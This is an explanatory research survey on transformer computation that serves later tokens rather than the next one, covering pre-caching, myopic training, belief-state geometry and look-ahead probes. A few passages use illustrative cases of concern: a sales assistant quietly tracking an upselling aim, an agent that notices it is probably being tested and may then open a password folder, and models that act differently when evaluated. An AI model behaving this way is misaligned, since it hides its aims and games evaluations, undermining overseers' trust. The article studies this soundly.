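# Can interpretability reach computation that shapes later behaviour but not the next output?

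## How can a model compute something that its next word does not depend on?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. To write an answer, a program picks one piece according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Interpretability is the field that examines the numbers inside such a network to find out how it produces its output. Much of the field's work explains why a model produced a particular word at a particular point. But some of what a network computes at one word may serve text that comes much later, such as the rhyme at the end of a line, and may barely affect the next word. Such computation is possible because of the structure of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

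### The parts of a transformer

A transformer receives text as *tokens*, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, an old OpenAI model that researchers still study because it is small, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A token's place in the text is its *position*. At each position, the network starts with a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token there, and passes it through a stack of *layers*. The smallest GPT-2 has twelve layers and vectors of 768 numbers. Every position goes through the same layers, with the same weights. Each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector, so the vector is a running sum of the token's starting vector (its *embedding*) and the updates from the layers so far. Researchers call this sum the *residual stream*. Its value at a given position after a given layer is a *state*.

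A layer has two parts, and attention comes first. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head computes three shorter vectors from the state at every position. In the plain-words account in *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026), the *query* describes the information to look for, the *key* describes the information available at a position, and the *value* holds the content to pass on. The head compares the query at one position with the keys there and at all earlier positions, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted mix of values to the state. Then the feedforward block transforms the state at that one position without access to any other. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the formulas, which in words come to this:

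*new state = old state + attention (old states here and earlier) + feedforward (this position alone)*

In a standard transformer, attention is the only operation that moves information between positions, and *Sightline* (2026) builds its theory on this fact. Hybrid models replace some attention layers with state-space layers, which also carry information between positions.

After the last layer, a matrix called the *unembedding* turns the final state into one score, or *logit*, per vocabulary token, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. Keys and values at earlier positions do not change as the text grows, so the program stores them in a *key-value cache* and computes only the new position at each step. These stored keys and values are a later position's only internal access to what the model computed at earlier positions.

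Studies of these states often use four tools. A *feature* is a direction in a model's activations (its internal vectors) that represents one recognisable property, such as "this text is in French". A *probe* is a small model trained to predict some property from another model's activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. In *activation patching*, researchers copy an internal state from one run into another to see what changes. A *steering vector* is a direction that researchers add to the activations to push the model towards some behaviour.

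### Three routes out of one state

The computation can be drawn as a grid, with positions from left to right and layers from bottom to top. For a model with three layers, the table below lists the most direct route from the state at position 2 after layer 1 to every other cell.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token output | out of reach | own column | attention | attention |
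| After layer 3 | out of reach | own column | attention | attention |
| After layer 2 | out of reach | own column | attention | attention |
| After layer 1 | out of reach | **start** | text only | text only |
| Embedding | out of reach | out of reach | text only | text only |

One route runs up the column to the prediction of the next token. In the second, the *cache route*, heads at later positions attend to this position's keys and values. They can do this in the very next layer or, as *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) notes, many layers further up, because the residual stream keeps adding information and seldom erases any. In the third, the *text route*, the state influences which token the model writes, and that token enters at the bottom of the next column, where it can affect all later computation.

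What a layer adds at one position can reach later positions through the key-value cache only from the next layer on. Oncescu, Morwani and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Recurrent Transformer* that this is because a standard layer computes its keys and values from the state that enters it, before it adds anything to that state.

No attention layer follows the last feedforward block, so what that block adds to a state can affect later text only by changing which token comes out. *Which State Should Prediction Read?* (Kim, 2026) demonstrates this with one of its designs, which processes every token twice, in one slot that stores context and another that predicts. Disabling the top layer for the storage slots does no harm, "because nothing reads it".

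The other consequence is that the number of layers limits how many times a model can update a state it carries from token to token. Suppose a model kept a running tally by reading the old tally at one token, updating it, and leaving the new one for the next token. Each update would move the tally up at least one layer. Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) write in *How VLMs Plan What's Next* that, in models that describe images, a state passed from answer to answer "would soon run out of layers". The language part of the model they studied has 36 layers, which allows at most 36 successive updates. They found that the model instead recomputes its progress at every token from the answers already written. The limit applies to repeated updating, not distance. A plan that the model forms once can stay in the cache for a thousand tokens, and any later position can read it in a single step.

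Only the text route gets around this. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that information can travel from later layers back to earlier ones only through written text, so any sufficiently long chain of steps has to pass through it. Text carries much less information than the model's internal state. One token from GPT-2's vocabulary carries fewer than 16 bits, while the state that produced it contains 768 numbers. The need to go through text comes from the standard transformer design, and a different design could remove it. Oncescu and colleagues built a transformer that computes the keys and values for later positions from each layer's output, so that a chain can continue within one layer. At 300 million parameters, their six-layer version predicted text better than a standard 24-layer model. The grid above would need redrawing for this design,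 and also for the models Korbak and colleagues mention that reason in continuous vectors without writing words down.

Computation that serves later text most likely happens in the lower and middle layers. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) ran Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on ten school mathematics problems, skipping one layer at a time, only at positions up to a chosen point. Skipping layers in the upper half had hardly any effect after that point, except for a few at the very top, although those same layers mattered a good deal for the prediction at their own position. An older, cruder experiment in *Attend First, Consolidate Later* (2024) had a similar result. Its models could still name capital cities when random vectors replaced the states of all earlier tokens, provided the replacement happened after about layer 20 to 25. Neither task needs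 much preparation, though, and one that did might use the upper layers differently.

### Almost everything touches its own output a little

This sort of computation nearly always has some connection to the next token, though people sometimes describe it as having none. The final state is a sum and the unembedding is a linear map, so the logits split into one term for each attention head and each feedforward block at that position. Ferrando and colleagues write out this decomposition. A component can also act indirectly, by changing what the layers above it compute. An experiment can show that these effects are negligible. The *next-token effect* is how much changing an internal state changes the prediction at that same position, and the *later effect* is how much it changes predictions at subsequent positions.

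The prompt is the exception. Generation has two phases, usually called *prefill* and *decode* (*TokenGate*, 2026). In prefill, the network processes the whole prompt and fills the cache, and in decode, it produces one token per step. During prefill, the model can compute a next-token prediction at every position, but only the last one is used, because the user has already supplied the other tokens. Computation at an earlier position can therefore affect the answer only through the cache, however strongly it affected the local prediction.

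Engineers use this to save time. *RidgeFill* (2026) runs the early part of a prompt through only the lower layers (16 of them in one 27-billion-parameter model) and uses the result to estimate what the state would have been in each higher layer. From these estimates it computes only what later tokens will use, which in an attention layer is the keys and values. It skips the higher feedforward blocks at those positions. Because the estimates are approximate, the answer can differ from the exact one, but skipping the next-word predictions at those positions does not itself change the answer.

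### A state with two coordinates

Suppose the state at one token position in a middle layer is two numbers, (2, 3), and the remaining layers at that position leave both unchanged. The next token is either "the" or "a". The unembedding gives "the" a logit equal to the first number and "a" a logit of 0, so softmax gives "the" a probability of 88%, whatever the second number is.

A few tokens later, a head in a higher layer reads the second coordinate. It puts half its attention on our position and the other half on positions where that coordinate is zero, so it adds 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 to the first coordinate of the later state, raising it from −1 to 0.5. The next word there is either "night", whose logit is the first coordinate, or "day", whose logit is 0, so "night" gets a probability of 62%.

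If we erase the 3 but leave the attention weights and the text in between unchanged, the probability of "the" stays at exactly 88%. The later state stays at −1, so "night" drops to 27% and "day" becomes more likely. Erasing the 2 instead makes "the" and "a" equally likely, but "night" stays at 62% as long as we hold the written text fixed. If we let the model continue freely, a different article might also change the later word through the text.

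Real unembeddings do have directions that they barely respond to. GPT-2's maps 768 numbers to scores for 50,257 tokens. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) reports that when its directions are ranked by how strongly the matrix responds to them, the response falls almost to zero after about the 755th. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) found that the state of a text's first token lies almost wholly in such "dark" directions, while later positions attend to it heavily. This is a somewhat weak example of preparation, because attention weights must sum to one even when a head has nothing useful to fetch, and the first token is a harmless place to put them.

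*What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (Kuleshova, Volodichev et al., 2026) shows that dark directions elsewhere in the text matter for content. The researchers gave models a string of 64 random tokens followed by the same string again, which a model normally copies almost perfectly. They then swapped the dark part of each state, defined as the 5% of directions to which the unembedding responds least, with the dark part from a different string. They did this over four consecutive layers, at every position except the first. In Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B, copying accuracy fell by up to 95 percentage points. Swapping directions to which the unembedding responds more strongly left copying largely intact, even though it damaged ordinary text prediction just as much. The effect was similar but milder in Llama 3.1 8B.

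This is similar to the two-coordinate example, but not identical. The swap changed nearly all positions at once, including the ones whose predictions it damaged, and it happened below the top of the stack, where higher layers can still turn a dark direction into a visible one. Normalisation complicates the arithmetic further. The network rescales the whole state to a standard size before the unembedding, so deleting even an unread coordinate makes the others larger. For a related reason, Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, measures damage by the gap between the highest and second-highest logits, because removing components shrinks the state and all the logits then inflate together.

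### Used now, used later, never used

A computation's effect on the next word and its effect on later behaviour can each be sizeable or negligible, which gives four cases. The later effect here means the effect through the cache, with the written text held fixed.

| Case | Next-token effect | Later effect | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used now | sizeable | negligible | a last adjustment in favour of "the" over "a" |
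| Used now and later | sizeable | sizeable | "the subject is plural", which favours "are" at once and "they" in the next sentence |
| Used only later | negligible | sizeable | the second coordinate above |
| Never used | negligible | negligible | a recalled fact about a person whom the text does not mention again |

A probe may well succeed in all four, because the information is present in all four.

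A simple mechanism comes close to the third row. Suppose a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and, much later, "Ada" again. At "Lovelace", an attention head records that the preceding token was "Ada". At the second "Ada", another head finds the position with that record and copies its token, "Lovelace". Kim split the transformer into two towers with separate weights, one to store context and one to predict. The recording heads were mainly in the storage tower. Disabling the three strongest raised the loss on copyable tokens by 0.095 to 0.202 nats (the usual unit of prediction error), compared with at most 0.020 for control heads. A probe on the top of the storage tower could predict the next token about as well as a table of word pairs. Kim built this separation into the model, whereas an ordinary transformer uses one vector for both jobs. Even in Kim's model, the predicting tower may also read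 what is stored at its own position, so the storage is only approximately limited to later outputs.

In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) built a cleaner case, in which they could specify exactly which computations are useful at each position. Their small two-layer transformer receives a random number and a switch at each position. When the switch is off, the right answer is the number itself. When it is on, the right answer is the sum of a sine function over the ten *preceding* numbers. The sine of the current number is therefore useless at its own position, whether the switch is on or off. The trained network computes it there anyway, which Wu and colleagues call pre-caching, and traces of it remain in the final state but do not affect the unembedding's output. When the switch is on only 1% of the time, there is about a 90% chance (0.99 to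 the tenth power) that none of the next ten positions can use a given sine. The same computation, from the same weights, then belongs to the third row on some inputs and to the fourth on most.

In ordinary writing, the third row would cover planning, goal-tracking and modelling the situation, which people care about more than sines. If the first line of a couplet ends in "light", the model might compute at the line break that the second line could end in "night", though that line will probably open with "The" whatever the rhyme. A sales assistant instructed to persuade every customer to take the more expensive contract has to keep some record of that aim while it explains how to reset a password, but the aim has no bearing on whether the next word is "button". An agent working on a company's files might register early on that the company looks invented and the task looks like a test. This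 doesn't change the next file name it lists, but it may change whether the agent later opens the folder of passwords. Korbak and colleagues note that models sometimes know when somebody is evaluating them and that this can affect how they behave.

Oskin's results suggest that there may be little such computation at a typical position. In a model of GPT-2's smallest size, Oskin identified the few dozen components that carry a given prediction, then removed everything else at that position. If the removed components were preparing for later tokens, the prediction should survive but the model should predict the following text less well. Loss on the following text rose no more than when Oskin kept an equally large random set instead; the median ratio of the two increases was 0.98 or 0.99 at every distance from 16 to 512 tokens. Oskin concludes that the removed components are not mainly storing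 information for later tokens. The comparison supports this less than it seems to, because keeping 57 random components out of 46,080 also removes nearly everything the position might have prepared. The two increases would therefore match even if the removed components did serve later text. It is more informative that both increases were small. Emptying the position raised the loss on the next sixteen tokens by less than 0.1, so later tokens can often be predicted without any one ordinary position. However, a median over ordinary positions would not reveal occasional positions that matter more to later text, such as a line break in a poem.

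## Why would training on the next token produce such computation?

A language model acquires most of its abilities in *pretraining*, where it predicts the next token at every position in text from a large corpus. The *loss* at a position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so it is close to zero for confident correct predictions and large for confident mistakes. Training can keep computation that helps predict only later tokens, because it adds up the losses at all positions before adjusting the weights.

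### How a later loss changes an earlier computation

The procedure, gradient descent, works out how the total loss would change if each weight rose slightly, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Together these rates of change form the *gradient*. The same weights operate at every position, so the gradient is a sum over all the places where they had an effect. Write ℓⱼ for the loss at position j, and ∇ᵢℓⱼ for the part of its gradient that comes from using the weights at position i. Attention only looks back, so the computation at position i can affect the losses at i and later, but no earlier ones. That leaves

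*gradient of the total loss = sum of ∇ᵢℓᵢ over every position i + sum of ∇ᵢℓⱼ over every pair with j later than i*

*The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026) calls the sum over single positions the prediction term and the sum over pairs the state term.

The two-coordinate state (2, 3) illustrates the state term. Its second coordinate had no effect on the choice between "the" and "a", but a later position read it and gave "night" a probability of 62%. If the corpus does have "night" there, a small increase in the 3 lowers the loss at the later position by about 0.19 times that increase and leaves the loss at the coordinate's own position unchanged. The prediction term for this coordinate is zero but the state term is not, so gradient descent strengthens the weights that produced the 3.

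During pretraining, the next token always comes from the corpus, whatever the model predicted. A state therefore cannot change the text that follows and can affect later losses only through the cache.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Wu and colleagues set out in 2024 to measure how much the state term matters in practice. They distinguished two reasons why earlier states might be useful at later positions. The *pre-caching* hypothesis is that the model computes things at one position because they will help later, even if they are irrelevant to the current prediction. The *breadcrumbs* hypothesis is that the features that best serve the current prediction happen to be the ones that are useful later. "The subject is plural" would be a breadcrumb, because the model uses it for the current prediction as well as later ones.

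To tell these apart, Wu and colleagues removed the state term. In *myopic training*, the network runs as usual and every position can attend to all earlier ones, but the loss at one position cannot adjust the computation at earlier positions. A myopic model can still use whatever is in the cache, but it never receives a training signal for putting something there. The *myopia gap* is the difference in loss between the best myopic model and the best ordinary one.

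They formally define a model as myopic if, with the earlier states held fixed, no change to the weights used at the present position would lower the loss summed over positions. They prove that training without the state term produces such a model, but the proof assumes a bowl-shaped loss with a single minimum. Real networks do not have such a loss, so the theorem gives a reason to use the method but does not guarantee that it will produce a myopic model.

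Ordinary models did far better than myopic ones on the sine task, where the right answer sometimes depends on the sines of the ten preceding numbers. Wu and colleagues scaled the losses so that a model that always outputs zero scores 1.26. Ordinary models scored between 0.003 and 0.096, depending on how often the task called for the sines, and myopic models scored between 0.97 and 1.26. An ordinary model can compute one sine per position in its first layer and add up ten of them in its second. Myopic training doesn't reward computing a sine at a position whose own output doesn't need it, so a myopic model's second layer would have to compute a complicated function of ten numbers at once.

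Multiplication gave a similar result when the numbers were long. Wu and colleagues trained a network the size of GPT-2 small from scratch to multiply numbers of up to eight digits. For a four-digit number times an eight-digit one, the ordinary model got the whole answer right 99% of the time and the myopic model 26%. Both were essentially perfect when neither number had more than four digits.

The results on ordinary English were very different. Trained from scratch with the same architecture on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens, the ordinary model reached a loss of 3.28 and the myopic model 3.40, a gap of 0.12. Another model, in which no position could see anything from earlier ones, reached 5.33. Seeing earlier positions lowered the ordinary model's loss by 2.05 and the myopic model's by 1.93, or 94% as much, even though the myopic model had no training to prepare for later tokens. The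 myopic model was slightly better near the start of a text, where it could use all its computation for the next token, and fell behind as the text grew longer.

Wu and colleagues also measured how much worse an ordinary model predicts the next token because it prepares for later ones. They trained a second network that took its information about earlier positions from the finished ordinary model and used its own weights only for the current position, so it had no need to prepare. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 better than the ordinary model's. They concluded that a model of this size relies mostly on breadcrumbs.

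Wu and colleagues then trained eight sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, both ways. The gap widened with size from 70 million parameters to 2.8 billion, which they read as a sign that larger models do more pre-caching. This is weaker evidence than the GPT-2 result because the runs started from Pythia models that had already completed ordinary training. The myopic versions therefore began with whatever preparation that training had taught them, and the gap partly reflects how much of it they lost. The largest model may have had more opportunity to lose it, because it took eight times as many training steps as the smallest, though each step was smaller.

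Wu and colleagues measured both terms in copies of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model saved at different stages of its original training, and the prediction term was consistently larger.

### Features that arrive through shared weights

Pre-caching and breadcrumbs are not the only possibilities. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) pick one state, at position i after some layer, and trace every path by which a training signal can reach the weights that produce it. They compute each gradient twice, once normally and once with that state *frozen*, meaning that the backward calculation treats it as a constant and no signal can pass through it. Comparing the results splits the total gradient exactly into three parts.

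| Part | Formula | Where the signal comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | ∇ℓᵢ − ∇ℓᵢ(frozen) | the state's effect on its own next token |
| Pre-cached | sum over j > i of [∇ℓⱼ − ∇ℓⱼ(frozen)] | the state's effect on later predictions |
| Shared | sum over all j of ∇ℓⱼ(frozen) | all paths that bypass the state |

Here ∇ without a subscript is the gradient with respect to all the weights, wherever they operate. Adding the three rows cancels the frozen terms and leaves the ordinary gradient.

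Training can produce such computation because the network uses the same weights at every position. Suppose a feature is useless at position i but helps predict the next token at position j. Training builds the feature because it helps at j, and the same weights then compute it at i as well. Rofin and colleagues call this *circuit sharing*. For example, a model that tracks whether a quotation is open, so that it can predict the closing mark, may do so at every word inside the quotation, even where this has no bearing on the next word.

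A small myopia gap therefore doesn't rule out computation that is used only later in the text. Myopic training leaves the shared part in place, so a myopic model can still compute information at one position that doesn't help it predict the next token. The losses at later positions can then train the model to use that information there, even though no training signal rewards preparing it in advance.

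Rofin and colleagues tested the idea on two artificial tasks. In *Majority*, a small transformer receives ten random tokens, then ten more drawn from whichever tokens were most frequent in the first ten. In *Conditioned Majority*, the second ten come from the tokens that most often followed the token "A". A useful feature is "the most frequent token so far" in the first task and "the preceding token is A" in the second. Neither helps predict the first ten tokens, because they are random. The researchers trained models with and without the myopic cut. They also trained some models with separate weights for the two halves of the sequence, which prevents the halves from sharing circuits.

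Probes found the features less reliably when the researchers blocked both pre-caching and circuit sharing than when they allowed either one. All versions of the model solved Majority with at least 96% accuracy, because a single attention head can count tokens. Conditioned Majority needs the same two-step mechanism as the "Ada Lovelace" example, and the myopic models reached only 76% accuracy on it, compared with at least 99% for the others.

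### What trains a model to track an Othello board

Othello is a better test of circuit sharing, because a fact about the board that is irrelevant to one move can be decisive for another. Rofin and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer on random games, written as lists of moves, and used probes to read the contents of each square from the model's internal states. They counted an occupied square as useful if switching the colour of its piece would change which moves were legal next. The model also represented useless squares, though less well than useful ones.

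To find out why, they trained the model a second time from the same starting weights on the same games in the same order. At each step, they measured how far each part of the gradient pushed the representation of a square towards its final form, and added up these amounts over the whole run. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for these totals.

| Part of the gradient | Useful squares | Useless squares |
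|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| All three | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For useless squares, the direct part is indistinguishable from zero, as expected, and the pre-cached and shared parts are both positive. Shared weights probably contribute more than pre-caching, though the two intervals barely overlap. The figures come from one model, 16 central squares and every fourth move, and Rofin and colleagues call the results for individual squares quite noisy.

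### Why one gap is 0.12 and another 0.76

Rofin and colleagues also trained small models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Over ten runs, the ordinary models reached an average loss of 2.53 and the myopic ones 3.29. This gap of 0.76 is six times the one Wu and colleagues found for GPT-2, although the TinyStories model is much smaller. It has four layers and fewer than a million weights outside its vocabulary tables, while GPT-2 has twelve layers and 124 million parameters in all. Among the Pythia models, by contrast, smaller models had smaller gaps.

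A likely reason is that the two teams block the gradient in different places. Wu and colleagues block it at the state, so the weights that turn the state into keys and values still learn from later losses. Rofin and colleagues write that they block it after the network has computed the keys and values. Those weights then learn only from each position's attention to itself, so a myopic model has to attend to earlier positions using keys that were not trained for that purpose.

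The right cut depends on what counts as preparation. An earlier position computes and stores its keys and values for later positions, so there is a case for counting them as preparation. But the stricter cut also damages a model's ability to use breadcrumbs, so the gap measured with it probably overstates the value of pre-caching as Wu and colleagues define it.

Other differences may contribute. The TinyStories models trained for 1,000 steps and GPT-2 for about 9,000, so some of the larger gap could be due to slower learning and would close with more training. The texts and vocabularies also differ. Training the same model separately with each cut would show how much the choice of cut matters.

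It is also unclear what the TinyStories models use pre-caching for. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical roles worked about as well in myopic models as in ordinary ones, so simple syntax does not require pre-caching. Of the 21 features that Rofin and colleagues examined, only the passage's position in the story came more from the pre-cached part than from the direct part, and only in the middle layers. This feature is unlikely to account for much of a 0.76 difference in loss.

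Both myopia gaps measure how much worse a network performs when it has to manage without preparation, not how much an ordinary model prepares. An ordinary model could prepare a great deal and still have a small gap if a myopic model can recompute the same things later with little loss in performance. The gaps are also averages, so rare cases barely affect them. If one token in a hundred depended on earlier preparation and its loss rose by 2 without it, the average loss would rise by only 0.02. A planned rhyme could easily be one of those tokens. Passages of 64 tokens also exclude longer-range plans.

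The attribution method Rofin and colleagues used for Othello can show where a particular feature came from, but someone has to name the feature in advance and train the model twice. That takes too much compute for a large model, so for Google's Gemma 2 they instead compared how much removing a feature changed the next token with how much it changed later ones.

### Does preparing for later tokens make the next prediction worse?

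If one state has to support the next prediction and also store information for later, the two jobs might interfere. Monea and colleagues tested this with a design that resembles Kim's two-slot transformer. They inserted a dummy token after every input token to make the prediction. Later positions could read a dummy token's keys and values for only the next 64 steps, so the input tokens had to store anything needed for longer. This version had a lower loss than a standard transformer at all five sizes they trained, and the gap grew from 0.042 at 53 million parameters to 0.068 at 1.68 billion.

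The growth is weaker evidence than it looks, because the separated design also does almost twice as much computation per token. Monea and colleagues built a control that does the same amount but uses the dummy token both for predicting and for long-term storage. The separated design beat this control by only 0.019 to 0.021, and that margin did not grow with model size. The rest of its lead seems to come from the extra computation. Wu and colleagues gained a similar 0.02 by removing GPT-2's need to prepare for later tokens. The experiments differ too much for the match to mean a lot, but both suggest that in models of up to 1.68 billion parameters, preparing for later tokens makes the next prediction only slightly worse.

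The separated models seem to prepare more. At every distance up to 512 tokens, their input tokens received a higher ratio of training signal from later losses to signal from the immediate prediction than positions in a standard transformer did. When Monea and colleagues limited the trained models to long-term storage from the last 64 tokens, the loss rose 1.4 to 2.2 times as much in the separated models as in the control.

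### Histories that differ only later on

There is also a theoretical reason to expect such computation, which starts from what perfect prediction requires. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, worked it out for text from *hidden Markov models*. These are simple random processes that move between a few hidden states and emit a token at each move. An observer who knows how the process works but sees only the tokens can keep a running probability for each hidden state. This list of probabilities is the *belief state*, and the observer updates it after each token x:

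*new belief = old belief × T(x), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one*

T(x) is a table with a row and a column for every hidden state. The entry in row a and column b is the probability that the process, when in state a, emits x and moves to state b. To get the probability of a whole string of future tokens, the observer multiplies the belief state by the table for each token in turn and adds up the entries of the result, as *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) sets out. The belief state therefore determines the probability of every possible continuation, so it contains more than the next-token probabilities.

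One of the two processes that Shai and colleagues used in their experiments is called RRXOR, for "random, random, XOR". It emits two random bits, then a 1 if they differ or a 0 if they match, and starts again. Suppose an observer knows where each group of three begins and has just seen its first bit. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, so the two possible histories give the same next-token prediction. But if the second bit is 1, the third is certain to be 1 after a first bit of 0, and 0 after a first bit of 1. A predictor that merged the two histories would predict the second bit just as well, but it would have to guess the third, with a loss of 0.69 nats every time.

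An observer who starts in the middle of the sequence also has to work out where the groups begin, which brings the number of distinct belief states to 36. Many of these states share a next-token prediction. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on RRXOR sequences and fitted a linear probe to recover the belief state from the residual stream. They then compared the distances between pairs of belief states in the probe's output with the distances in theory. The theoretical distances explained 95% of the variation in the probe's distances, while distances between next-token predictions explained only 31%.

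The probe recovered the whole arrangement only when it read the states from all layers together, and it did poorly on the final layer alone. For the other process, Mess3, in which different belief states imply different next-token predictions, the final layer did contain the arrangement. We would expect this difference if a model can drop distinctions just before the output when the next token does not depend on them.

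The theory does not settle where a transformer should compute these distinctions. A recurrent network carries forward only its current state, so Shai and colleagues can appeal to a theorem that the state must contain everything about the past that bears on the future if the network is to predict perfectly. A transformer keeps its earlier positions in the cache, so in the RRXOR example it could leave the first bit unused until it has to predict the third, and look it up then. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the implication for transformers is "much less obvious", and offer it as a hypothesis that their results support. They also mention a hand-built transformer that solves RRXOR without representing the belief states linearly, so the arrangement they found is not the only possible solution.

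The experiments also did not test whether the model uses what the probe recovered. The finding shows that a trained transformer contains information about the future beyond the next token. It does not show that later positions read that information from the cache, since they could compute their own belief states afresh. Either pre-caching or circuit sharing could have produced the result, because a feature that is useless after the first bit of a group is essential after the second. The processes were also tiny, with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens.

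*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) extends the idea to any kind of text, defining a belief state as a summary of the past that is as good as the full past for predicting the whole future. It also trains transformers to predict their own next internal state, so that they form such summaries. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the theory to agents that interact.

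Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) report the closest test on real language models in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They gave six open models, including Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, strings of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. They designed 30 of the hidden Markov models for the study, so the language models had almost certainly never seen those in training. After enough letters, linear probes recovered the belief states, explaining 83% to 99% of their variation at the best layer. When they shuffled the belief states among positions, the probes failed almost completely.

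Some of this information went beyond the next token. In two of the four families of processes, the models' states predicted the belief state better than the true next-token probabilities could. A third family gave mixed results. In the fourth, Mess3, the models' states had no advantage, as the theory requires, because the next-token probabilities already determine the belief state.

Balcells and colleagues also edited the states to represent a different belief, and the models' next-token predictions shifted to match it. Such an edit usually changes the next-token probabilities that the belief implies, so it cannot show that the rest of the belief has any effect. So they tried edits that changed the belief but kept those probabilities the same, and probes in higher layers could still detect the change. They write that it "remains unresolved" whether the additional information affects predictions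 at later positions.

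## What can probes read about text that has not been written yet?

Balcells and colleagues could check their probes against known belief states because they knew the processes that generated the letters. Nobody knows the belief states for ordinary text, so researchers train probes to predict the text the model goes on to write, which they can observe. These *look-ahead probes* have recovered upcoming words, the topic of the next paragraph and the length of a whole answer. But much text is predictable without planning, so whether such a result shows planning depends on what the researchers compare it with.

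### How a look-ahead probe works

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, applied the method to general text. They took 1,200 passages from the Pile, a large public text collection, had three models continue them by always choosing the most probable token, and stored the models' states. For each layer and each distance k, they then trained a linear probe to predict the token k places ahead from a single state:

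*predicted probabilities = softmax(W × state + b)*

Training changes the matrix W and the vector b but not the language model. Ma and Rui trained the probes on 1,000 passages and tested them on the other 200. They counted a prediction as correct if the actual token was among the probe's top five. Their baseline had no access to activations and predicted the most frequent tokens.

Accuracy fell steadily with distance. At eight tokens, it was no better than the word-frequency baseline in any layer of the three models. In rhyming couplets, a similar probe did far better at about the same distance, so the method can find information about text that far ahead when it is there.

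The result on general text is still a little uncertain because each probe has hundreds of millions of weights, one for every combination of vocabulary token and state dimension, while the 1,000 passages supplied only about 100,000 training examples. More data might reveal a weak signal at eight tokens. But *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports a similar result for models' written reasoning. Top-five accuracy exceeded 50% only for the next two tokens, and probes could predict tokens further ahead only in tasks whose solutions follow a regular pattern.

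### Several tokens from one state

The method goes back to *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023), a study of GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters and 28 layers. GPT-J continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". Pal and colleagues asked whether the state at "in" already contains "York" as well as "New".

The researchers tried four ways of reading the state. One linear probe predicted the later token directly, and another predicted the final state at the later position, which GPT-J's unembedding then turned into a token. The other two methods used the rest of the model to read the state. In the third, the researchers copied the state into the last position of an unrelated prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", and let GPT-J continue from there. The fourth method replaced the words of that prompt with ten vectors trained to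 extract as much as possible from the state. The table gives each method's accuracy at its best layer, in per cent.

| Method | Next token | 2 ahead | 3 ahead | 4 ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe for the token | 85.7 | 27.5 | 19.4 | 14.7 |
| Linear probe for the later state | 98.0 | 29.2 | 19.0 | 15.8 |
| Copied into a fixed prompt | 97.0 | 20.8 | 30.0 | 36.5 |
| Copied into a trained prompt | 97.0 | 48.4 | 43.7 | 46.9 |

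For the token two places ahead, a table of word-pair frequencies scored 20.1%.

The linear probes get worse with distance but the fixed prompt gets better, probably because the two copying methods also give the model the words in between. To predict the fourth token, GPT-J has the copied state and the first three tokens of the real continuation, and those three tokens are often enough to predict the fourth. The 46.9% therefore doesn't mean that the state alone determines the fourth token nearly half the time. A fairer baseline would give GPT-J the same words without the copied state, but the only baseline of that kind Pal and colleagues report, one that doesn't use the state, is the word-pair table.

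The tests also covered only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. With the trained prompt, accuracy two tokens ahead was 26% where GPT-J's confidence in its next token was below 30%, and 95% where it was above 90%. Multi-token names like "New York" do not account for this, since accuracy on them was about the same or slightly lower.

The next token was easiest to read from the last layer, but the token after it was easiest to read from the middle layers, around layer 14. This fits the RRXOR result, where distinctions that mattered only later were hard to find in the final layer.

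### Topics, answers and lengths

Later studies tried to predict properties of a whole passage. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained small neural networks with one hidden layer to predict six properties of a response from the model's state at the end of the prompt. The properties were the response's length, the number of reasoning steps, which animal would appear in a story, which of five options the model would choose after explaining itself, whether its answer would be right (which they call confidence), and whether it would correctly judge a statement true or false. They tested four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and their base models.

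The probes beat chance on all the classification tasks. In the chat models, their predictions of answer length and number of reasoning steps correlated strongly with the real values. The probes also worked on datasets they had not been trained on, though less accurately. When Dong and colleagues asked the chat models to estimate how long their answers would be, the models did poorly.

Predicting the model's choice among five options is probably the best evidence here. A small probe trained on a limited set of questions can hardly learn to answer common-sense questions on its own, so if it can predict which option the model will choose, the model has probably already done most of the reasoning needed to choose it. But Dong and colleagues enlarged their datasets with responses they cut off a few tokens before the answer. By then the explanation has often made the choice obvious, so some of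 the probe's success may come from text the model had already written.

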